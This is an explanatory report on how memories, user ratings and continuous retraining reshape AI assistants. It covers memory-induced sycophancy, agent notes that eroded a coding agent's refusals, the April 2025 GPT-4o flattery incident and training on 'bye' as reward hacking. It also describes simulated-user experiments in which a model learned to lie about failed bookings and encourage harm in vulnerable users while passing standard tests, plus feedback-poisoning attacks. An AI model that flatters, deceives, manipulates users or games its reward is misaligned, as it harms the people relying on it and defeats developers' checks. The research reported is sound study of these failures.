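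Deleting a memory completely can also take several steps. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a subject but doesn't delete the original source, and deleting a chat can leave behind a note made from it. To remove the spelling preference, the user would have to delete the note, the original chat and any other copies. If the user has a personal account and leaves the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on, OpenAI may also train on their chats and memories, and the correction could then reach the model's weights.

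Anthropic's Claude has a similar feature, on by default for individual users. Since August 2026, these users have been able to view, edit and delete what Claude remembers topic by topic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). Claude leaves out subjects such as health and religion unless the user opts in. Anthropic also lets people import memories from other companies' assistants, so notes those assistants wrote can end up in Claude's prompt.

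Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own figures for how reliably ChatGPT uses stored information. Between 2025 and 2026, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% and adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, so ChatGPT still failed to follow a preference in more than a quarter of cases. These figures measure whether ChatGPT uses what it remembers, but for some questions it should ignore a memory.

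### Memory and agreement

*PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy as a failure in which a user's stored beliefs or personal attributes influence an answer that should be neutral and factual. OpenAI has acknowledged that memory sometimes made ChatGPT more sycophantic, and two groups of researchers have tried to measure the effect in several models.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations between 38 students and a chatbot that ran on GPT 4.1 Mini. Each student sent an average of 90 messages. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the person had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers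 and agreed with the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time.

Each model answered without context, with a student's full conversations, and with a memory profile that a model had distilled from those conversations. The table shows the share of sycophantic answers without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, when the model was given each kind of history.

| Model | No context | Full conversations | Memory profile |
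|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Unrelated conversations generated by another model also raised the rate, by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini, so part of the effect does not depend on the user. The researchers had to build their own simple memory system because companies don't offer their memory features through the interface that researchers use to run experiments.

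Bensal and colleagues, who work for the AI company Writer, tested three commercial memory services called Mem0, MemOS and Zep. They took 598 questions about science, medicine and morals and simulated short conversations in which a user defended a wrong answer. They then asked the question in a new session. Their measure was the share of initially correct answers that switched to the user's wrong one:

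sycophancy = *p*(user's wrong answer with history | correct answer without history)

On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched its answer 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation and 41.2% of the time when it had Mem0's notes instead. On science and medicine, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%. The model may have made some of the moral switches because it took the question to be about what the user thought was right. That would still be a problem for someone who wanted independent advice.

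The researchers also varied the notes and the surrounding instructions separately. With minimal instructions, replacing the conversation with notes raised the rate on moral questions from 12.6% to 27.7%. Keeping the conversation but presenting it as memory raised the rate to 21.4%. Both the notes and the instructions contribute, which supports Jain and colleagues' suspicion about instructions but does not fully explain their result.

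Extraction seems to do harm mainly by dropping the assistant's side of the conversation. With Mem0, the rate was nearly the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistaken moral view (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%). It fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the correction, presumably because the notes then recorded the change of mind. When Bensal and colleagues replaced the notes with a summary of both sides, the rate fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and recall improved slightly on a separate test. The summaries could not reconcile old information with new, so they might work less well over a long history. Still, the result suggests that much of the problem comes from what developers choose to have the memory record, which they can change.

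### Notes that agents write for themselves

An agent can also write its own notes after a task, as in the shared store of rules that Tablan and colleagues built. It might save a strategy, a record of what worked, or a procedure it can reuse. The notes are meant to help it do better next time, but Ai and colleagues found that this is hard to achieve. They assembled 11 datasets of general, legal and academic tasks. A language model played the user and commented on a system's answers to one set of tasks, and the researchers then tested the system on new ones.

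Three specialised memory systems, all running on the small model Qwen3-8B, did not consistently beat plain search through the raw records. On tasks with short prompts and long answers, the model did better with no memory. Ai and colleagues think this is because these systems treat feedback as facts to look up. A comment such as "you should have cited the statute first" is more useful as advice for the next task. Storing a lot of feedback does not necessarily mean that a system learns much from it, though real users and larger models might give better results.

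What an agent learns may also be harmful. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent practice on software problems for three rounds and distill strategies from its earlier attempts. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose weights did not change. Before the practice, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the success rate of such requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The study compared this memory with an empty one, so it is unclear whether these particular strategies weakened the refusals or whether any large amount of coding material would have done the same.

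In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a history of past actions and ratings, followed by a new request for which the action that had worked before would be wrong. In one, a medical agent that had received good feedback for reassuring people recommended deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful action in over 60% of cases, and never did so without the history. The researchers designed the histories to be misleading, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in real use.

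The researchers also let an agent build up a history by itself. The agent, running on Qwen2.5-72B, dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed, so the test at round 50 gave no warning. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to associate refunds with good ratings.

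*MemEvoBench* (2026), a later benchmark of such failures, describes a similar risk with health advice. An agent might save the claim that caffeine relieves headaches because one user said it had helped, though it could be bad advice for the next person. Warning the model about its memories helps only partly. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat memories as references and decide independently, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original level.

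### Storing preferences as activations

Software can also carry feedback forward without writing any notes. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, describe a way to store a user's preferences as a direction in a model's activations. For each past session, the software records the activations for the model's first reply and for a reply it gave after feedback. It subtracts the first from the second and averages the differences over the user's *S* sessions:

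*v* = (1/*S*) Σ (*h* after feedback − *h* before feedback)

When the user asks something new, the software adds *αv* to the activations at one layer, where *α* sets the strength. Real activation vectors contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If three sessions give differences of (2, 1), (2, −3) and (2, 2), the average is (2, 0). The second number varied with the topic and cancelled out, while the first stayed the same and so may represent a lasting preference, such as wanting to see every step of a derivation.

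Wang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles. Each user held 60 conversations with the model. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then compared answers on new topics. It was given the user's profile but not told which answers the method had changed. In the best set-up, the average Elo rating, a score based on pairwise comparisons, rose from 1364 to 1605 for the smaller model and from 1342 to 1592 for the larger. Under the standard Elo formula, a gap of this size corresponds to winning about four comparisons in five.

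For five of the users, the researchers also tried directions taken from other users. On the smaller model, a user's own direction did better by only 32 to 72 points, so much of the overall gain probably came from changes that most of these users wanted, and a smaller part from changes specific to each user. Language models played both the users and the judge, so the results also need to be checked with people. Wang and colleagues caution that users may prefer flattery or unwarranted confidence, and that the method would reinforce those preferences too.

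A user could not read and correct such a vector as they could a note. The developer could measure its effect by switching it off, but that would not show which preferences it contains. The vector also fits only one model checkpoint, so the developer may have to compute it again after an update.

### Reading a memory and predicting its effect

Stored text seems to avoid this problem because anyone with access can read it, which helps when something goes wrong. Shao and colleagues could trace the refund habit to a particular episode because the agent's history was in plain language, and a developer could delete that episode without retraining the model.

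Reading a note is a poor way to predict its effect. Bensal and colleagues trained a small language model to predict, from the question and the notes, whether memory would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. For most combinations, it scored below 70% on a standard measure of ranking accuracy, where 50% is chance. The researchers concluded that the signal was too weak for a reliable filter, even though the notes were fully readable and they had hundreds of examples. A more capable model might have done better.

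The dependable way to measure a note's effect is to run the same question several times with the note and several times without it. This takes little compute for one note and one question. But notes can change one another's effects, and 20 notes can be combined in more than a million ways (2²⁰). OpenAI's memory serves hundreds of millions of users, each with a different and changing *M*, so the company can test only a small sample of the systems people use.

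Developers can make that sample more realistic by testing with filled memories. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), for example, checks whether an agent can tell when to ignore, limit, update or use what it retrieves. But results from one memory system may not apply to another. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with the profiles that Jain and colleagues built, while the closely related GPT-5.2 became far more sycophantic on moral questions with Mem0. With no history, GPT-5.2 gave the users' wrong answer to only about 1% of those questions, so a test with an empty memory would have missed the problem almost entirely.

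## How user ratings change a model when it is retrained

When a user gives a response a thumbs-up, the system logs the rating with the conversation, and the developer may later train a new checkpoint on that log. Unlike a saved memory, the rating has no effect on the next conversation.

### From a click to a reward signal

Meta published an unusually detailed account of this process in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained versions of the company's chatbot on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can leave on a message. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers collected a million logged responses, each with up to ten turns of the conversation before it, and labelled a response 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 if not. They added examples with hearts until these made up 10% of the data. At the natural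 rate, a program could have been right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart.

They then trained a reward model, a second network that takes a conversation and a response and estimates the probability that a user would give the response a heart. The reward model scores the many new responses the chatbot writes during training, which no users rate. It can learn only from what users did, and they gave hearts mostly in friendly chats, recommendations and personal writing, often to end a conversation warmly. Users rarely gave hearts to refusals, so the reward model sometimes scored a refusal poorly even when refusing was right.

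Users can also compare answers. ChatGPT occasionally shows two responses and asks which is better, a feature that Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, call comparison mode. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model:

*p*(A preferred to B) = *σ*(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where *σ*(*s*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ)

Here *r* is the score the reward model gives an answer. The formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A if A scores one point more than B, and a 50% chance if the scores are equal. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

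Developers usually combine ratings with other reward signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The weight on each signal affects how the model behaves after training. Han and colleagues used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, both based on paid annotators' judgements, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts.

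The last stage changes the chatbot itself. In Meta's version, the chatbot wrote four responses to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and training made the highest-scoring response more likely. Training ran for roughly 10,000 steps and took one to two days on 256 specialised chips.

### The training objective and its solution

A model that did nothing but maximise a reward model's score could end up writing strange text that happened to score well. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. For a prompt *x* and possible answers *y*, the training tries to maximise

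average reward *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the starting ones. It is the average of log(new probability / starting probability) over the answers the new model gives. KL is zero if nothing has changed and positive otherwise. The number *β* determines how heavily training penalizes this change.

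This problem has an exact solution:

*p*new(*y* | *x*) = *p*start(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*) / *Z*(*x*)

*Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the new probability of an answer is proportional to its starting probability times exp(*r*/*β*). If we call the right-hand side *p*\*, the objective can be rewritten as *β* log *Z*(*x*) − *β* × KL(new model ‖ *p*\*). The first term does not depend on the new model, and the second is largest when the KL is zero, which happens only when the new model equals *p*\*.

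The formula describes an ideal end point, which real training only approaches. Nobody can compute *Z*(*x*), because it is a sum over every possible text. But the formula does show what the reward moves the model towards.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan, and the chatbot can give either an honest answer or a flattering one. A quality signal gives the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering answer 0.6. A ratings signal, which predicts what users will like, gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The starting model is equally likely to give either answer, and *β* is 0.1. All these numbers are invented. The total reward is

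*r* = quality + *w* × ratings

where *w* is the weight on ratings.

| Weight on ratings (*w*) | Reward, honest answer | Reward, flattering answer | Probability of the honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 88% |
| 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.825 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 1.175 | 1.275 | 27% |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.50 | 12% |

The quality scores and the weight on quality are the same in every row. The honest answer still goes from a large majority to a small minority, because the flattering answer's lead in ratings (0.4) is larger than the honest answer's lead in quality (0.2). The two leads cancel out when *w* is 0.5.

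The last row also shows what the penalty does. If the model kept its starting probabilities, its average reward would be 1.40 and the penalty would be zero. If it always flattered, the reward would be 1.50 and the penalty 0.07, leaving 1.43. With 12% honest answers, the reward is 1.476 and the penalty 0.033, leaving 1.443, slightly more than in either of the other cases.

With a smaller *β*, the change is more abrupt. If *β* were 0.02, the probability of the honest answer would fall from 88% to 12% as *w* rose from 0.4 to 0.6, so a developer who tested only 0.4 would see little sign of trouble. The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave the flattering answer only 1% of the time, even with *w* at 1 and *β* at 0.1 it would give that answer only about 7% of the time after retraining. A developer can use the formula to predict these results when there are two answers with known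 scores, but in practice there are countless possible answers, and nobody has scored them for flattery.

### Learning directly from thumbs

Some methods don't use a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues' method, DPO, trains the chatbot directly on pairs of answers in which a person preferred one to the other. But a thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a single answer, not a pair. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) developed KTO for this kind of data. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists whose theory of how people perceive gains and losses inspired it.

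For each rated answer, KTO calculates *r* = log(new probability / starting probability), which is positive if training has made the answer more likely. It also estimates *z*₀, the KL between the new and starting models. In the simplest version, training tries to reduce these losses:

- for an answer users liked, 1 − *σ*(*β*(*r* − *z*₀));
- for an answer users disliked, 1 − *σ*(*β*(*z*₀ − *r*)).

For a liked answer, with *β* set to 1 for simplicity, *r* and *z*₀ are both 0 before training and the loss is 0.5. If the model makes the answer twice as likely without changing much else, *r* rises to 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.33. If the model changes so crudely that *z*₀ also rises to 0.69, the loss stays at 0.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that, because such crude changes don't reduce the loss, training pushes the model to learn what specifically made the answer good.

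The curve *σ* is nearly flat at both ends, so answers with an extreme *r* have little influence. This gives some protection against mistaken clicks, because a liked answer may be mislabeled if the model has come to give it a very low probability. But the label may also be correct and the answer hard to learn from, in which case useful feedback has little effect in KTO.

In Ethayarajh and colleagues' tests, KTO did as well as DPO or better on models with 1 to 30 billion weights. With one 7-billion-weight model, it still beat DPO after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the liked answers. Most of the data came from academic collections of comparisons, which the researchers split into good and bad answers, so the results show that a yes-or-no signal can be enough to train on but are weaker evidence on whether ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a good signal.

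### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o is the best-known case in which user ratings may have changed a model in a way its developer didn't expect. The update included a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, more recent data, and changes to memory, each of which had looked beneficial by itself.

Before release, OpenAI put the combined model through its usual checks. Automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers who talked to it said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.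 The company had to decide whether a few testers' concerns outweighed the good test results, and it released the model.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the model's increased flattery. OpenAI judged such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of clicks. If people reward flattery, training on their clicks makes the model more flattering, and the more flattering model then does better in the test.

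The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This reduced the problem quickly because it required no training. On Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

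In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In its second, on 2 May, it gave an "early assessment" that each of the changes may have contributed to the sycophancy. The company believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had evidence that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but no evidence that it did so in general.

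This account fits the invented example, in which a new signal overwhelms an old one that hasn't changed. But OpenAI did not publish how much weight it gave each signal, or the result of training the same model without the thumbs signal. That experiment is the obvious way to find out how much the ratings mattered. People often cite the case as proof that thumbs-up data made ChatGPT sycophantic, but OpenAI did not claim that much.

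OpenAI noticed the problem about two days after the full release and had a tentative cause within a week. Both took less time than the usual gap between major updates. It restored the old version without explaining what had changed inside the network. OpenAI's main failure was not predicting the problem. It has since said it will test for sycophancy before release and hold back a model over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good.

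### Training on simulated users

Several months earlier, researchers had shown that training on ratings could produce much worse behaviour than flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on those ratings with KTO, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving. They used four settings:

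- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as return to a drug, and rated the chatbot highly if it supported them. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the chatbot's booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who did it had a good experience and gave better ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks.
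- In political conversations, users liked agreement. The model learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

The behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In this first experiment, all the simulated users gave ratings that rewarded harmful answers, which is unrealistic, especially in therapy. The researchers therefore reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement and the rest preferring sound advice. The model received some background on each user, and it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% while treating the others properly. It did so even when the background didn't describe those users as gullible. No single way of answering could have pleased both groups, so the training rewarded the model for telling them apart.

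Standard tests mostly missed the change. Williams and colleagues used two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, and the harmful models often scored about the same as the original. The model that targeted 2% of users showed no difference from the original. The tests did not contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour, so they did not trigger it.

The remedies had mixed results. In one, the researchers added conversations from public safety datasets to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but the model's scores on the standard tests improved. A developer who relied on those scores would have been more confident in a model that was still harmful.

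In a second approach, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed harmful conversations before training. This often helped. In the booking setting, the chatbot no longer learned to lie about successful bookings, but it learned instead to steer people away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

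Williams and colleagues found similar effects in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights, so the result isn't limited to one small model. Simulation can show that a common training method will lead a model to find and use such strategies if some people reward them, but not how many real people do. The researchers also call the advice setting unrealistic. In their main experiments, they rewarded models only for user ratings, whereas OpenAI and Meta combine ratings with quality and safety signals that discourage such strategies.

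### Evidence from real users

Williams and colleagues did not experiment on real people, partly for ethical reasons, but they cite a study from the same period that did. Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators, who were not ordinary users, into accepting wrong answers about facts and code. Han and colleagues later ran a test with the public. Their test is also closer to how companies train models, because it kept the signals for helpfulness and safety.

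An experiment randomly assigned Meta AI users to one of three versions of the chatbot, which differed only in how much weight hearts were given in training. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

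Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase means about 1,280 per million messages instead of 1,000. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%.

The version with the highest weight on hearts showed a form of reward hacking, repeatedly saying goodbye in some conversations even when the user had given no sign of leaving. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often left hearts at the end of a chat. The reward model learned this association, and the chatbot then produced more goodbyes. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

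This is much milder than what happened in the simulations. But hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may be more likely to reward the wrong behaviour. To find out what had changed, Han and colleagues read samples of conversations and measured how positive their tone was. These methods would show a general increase in cheerfulness, but they could easily miss harmful behaviour towards 2% of users.

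Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied whether people give high ratings to conversations that may be bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, they analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to form a false picture of reality, or to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner and appeared to send them unchanged. Even the most common severe form appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

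In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received thumbs-up more often than the baseline. This is close to what Williams and colleagues had to assume, that some real users reward answers that may harm them. However, the researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, measured the potential for harm and usually couldn't observe what happened afterwards. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. And some users may want to defer to an AI, so a high rating isn't necessarily a mistake.

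*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment that may help explain why people rate this way. The researchers had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI and then choose which one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer who counted choices would learn which AI people enjoyed, but might wrongly conclude that it was also the most useful.

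Sharma and colleagues found that a more careful reward signal does not reliably solve the problem. They tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it too sometimes preferred the answer with more disempowerment potential.

### One user's votes

One user's ratings can change the answers a model gives to everyone. *LLM Hypnosis*, a 2025 MIT study by Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, simulated a user who could only write prompts and vote on the model's own answers, and who used those votes to favour a false claim or an insecure way of writing code. The researchers mixed this user's feedback with ordinary feedback and trained open models with about 7 billion weights on the result. The changes appeared even in answers to people who asked about the subject in a normal way.

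In the main experiments, 10% of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker. The researchers invented an animal and asked the model to choose between a false claim that the animal existed and a correct statement that it didn't. The model picked the false claim 5% of the time before training and up to 65% of the time afterwards. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only that score would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

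The effect was mostly much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, it went back to its original answers about invented animals and false financial news. Even with 10,000 examples, half of them from the attacker, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception and appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it believe something new. The effect also seems to have been much smaller with DPO than with KTO.

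An attacker is very unlikely to supply a tenth of all feedback at ChatGPT's scale. More worryingly, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious examples, not their share. When the researchers mixed 100 of them with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose a false financial headline in 73% of two-option questions, up from 34% before training. It is unknown whether this holds for much larger datasets and models. Companies may also filter feedback or limit how much each account contributes, and the researchers could not test such safeguards. They reported the weakness to major developers.

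### What ratings are good for

Despite these problems, developers have good reasons to use ratings. Users know what they were trying to do, while a paid annotator reading a question about an unfamiliar programming library or a family dispute often doesn't. OpenAI says its thumbs signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave hearts to a larger share of messages, or who gave more thumbs-up, were more likely to remain active in their second week. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. This is a correlation, and users who stay don't necessarily benefit, but it suggests that the ratings carry some information.

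Careless ratings are a problem that statistics can partly solve. Cai and Li propose to show users answers from two models, one of which is known to be better. If careful judges prefer the better model's answer with probability *μ*, a particular user will choose it with probability

½ + *η* × (*μ* − ½)

where *η* is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who judges carefully. If *μ* is 0.7, a careful user picks the better model 70% of the time and a random clicker 50%. After enough choices, the developer can estimate each person's *η* and train only on the attentive users, which improved the trained models in Cai and Li's experiments. The method would not remove an attentive user's taste for flattery, however, and a malicious user who votes sensibly most of the time might pass as attentive.

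Ratings can also help developers predict fairly well, before release, whether users will give a new model more hearts or fewer. Before they trained any chatbot on hearts, Han and colleagues tested whether their reward model could predict the public's reaction to a new version. They ran ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average predicted score with the change in hearts when it had gone live. The correlation was 0.95.

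But it predicts only hearts, and it scored the goodbyes highly, so its scores did not reveal the problem. The researchers could trace that habit to the training data because the word "bye" is easy to count. They were less confident about subtler changes, because reading samples and measuring tone, they wrote, would not scale and could not capture finer differences in behaviour. They thought ratings made the task harder because users, not researchers, decide what the signal rewards. A developer who uses paid annotators can look up their written guidelines, but users have no guidelines for giving hearts, so the developer has to work out from the trained model what they were rewarding.

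## Systems that retrain continuously on live use

Some companies retrain their models on user feedback every few hours, so the people using one checkpoint supply the training data for the next. Developers have much less time to study each update than OpenAI had with GPT-4o, but problems can show up in the data much sooner.

### Tay and recommender systems

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated an American teenager, on Twitter on 23 March 2016, and withdrew it within a day because it had posted racist and misogynistic messages. There is little evidence of what Tay learned from its users, though people still cite it as the classic case of an AI that learned bad behaviour from them. Two days after the release, Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability, but he did not describe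 it. Journalists found that anyone could make Tay post a sentence by telling it "repeat after me", which requires no learning. Tay also wrote offensive messages without that command, but Microsoft has not published a technical account of how Tay used what people told it. Users may have changed its weights, added to a store of phrases, or influenced only the conversation they were in.

Recommender systems, which choose videos, posts or products for people, have a longer history of learning from use. They often train on clicks, and people can click only on what the system shows them. Suppose someone likes cooking and astronomy videos equally but happens to click on more cooking videos in the first week. The system then shows more cooking videos, collects more clicks on them, and gets little data that could correct the error.

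*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a further problem. Recommendations can change what people like or drive some of them away, so a recommender can improve its score by changing its users as well as by predicting them better. In a toy simulation, adding meta-learning, an outer training process that adjusts how a system learns, led systems to do this. The paper's remedy was to keep moving each system to different users, so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. The simulation suggests that a developer could create this incentive by accident, through a technical change that seems unrelated to users, but it is not evidence that commercial recommenders manipulate people.

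### How Cursor trains Tab

Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next edit and either displays it or does nothing. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes even a perfect model would lack the information to predict what the programmer was about to do. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a competing product, handled this with a separate filter, according to Jain's account of an investigation by Parth Thakkar. The filter combined 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, into a score, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted the model itself to learn when to display nothing.

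Jain explains the idea with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and displaying nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability *p*, its expected reward is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will show a suggestion only if it has at least that chance of success. Cursor can set any threshold by changing the two numbers. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

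To increase the average reward, *J*, Cursor uses a form of reinforcement learning called the policy gradient. The formula is

∇*J*(*θ*) = average of *R*(*s*, *a*) × ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*, *θ*)

Here *s* is the state of the programmer's code, *a* is what the model does, *R* is the reward and *π* is the probability the model gives to that action. The symbol ∇ means the direction of change in the weights that most quickly increases the quantity after it. Cursor can compute everything on the right from its logs, without knowing why users accept or reject a suggestion.

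For a small example, take a model with a single weight *θ* that displays a suggestion with probability *σ*(*θ*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻*ᶿ*). At *θ* = 0 it displays one half of the time. Suppose users accept only 10% of suggestions in some situation. Out of 100 requests, the model displays 50 suggestions, of which users accept 5 and reject 45. The derivative of log *σ*(*θ*) is 1 − *σ*(*θ*), or 0.5, so the average over all requests is

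(5 × 0.75 × 0.5 − 45 × 0.25 × 0.5) / 100 = −0.0375

With a step size of 10, *θ* falls to −0.375, and the model now displays a suggestion 41% of the time.

The next step needs new data, because the formula averages over actions from the current model. The old log contains 50 suggestions per 100 requests, but the new model would display only 41, so reusing the log would make the next step about 23% too large. With real models, the old log also contains no reactions to suggestions that only the new model would make, which is a worse problem. Cursor therefore has to release each checkpoint to find out how people respond to it, so its method requires the dependence on earlier output that Krueger and colleagues treated as a hazard.

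Each step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which Tab handles roughly 25 to 33 million requests at its average rate. According to Jain, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer suggestions that users would have rejected, which was the purpose of the reward.

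An engineer could have read the weight that Copilot's filter gave to each of its 11 inputs. Jain presumes that Tab internally estimates whether the user will accept a suggestion, but writes that Cursor leaves this to the optimiser. Cursor chose the threshold and can check whether users' behaviour fits it, but has not described how the model decides.

### How Cursor trains Composer

Composer carries out longer tasks and uses tools to read files and run commands. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments, which reproduce a programmer's computer well. Simulating the programmer is much harder, and Jackson and colleagues give this as the main reason for training on live use.

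In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current checkpoint and converts their responses into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights and runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the checkpoint. The cycle takes about five hours, which allows four or five releases a day. Users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect responses to take longer as agents take on longer tasks. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because people would be judging finished work.

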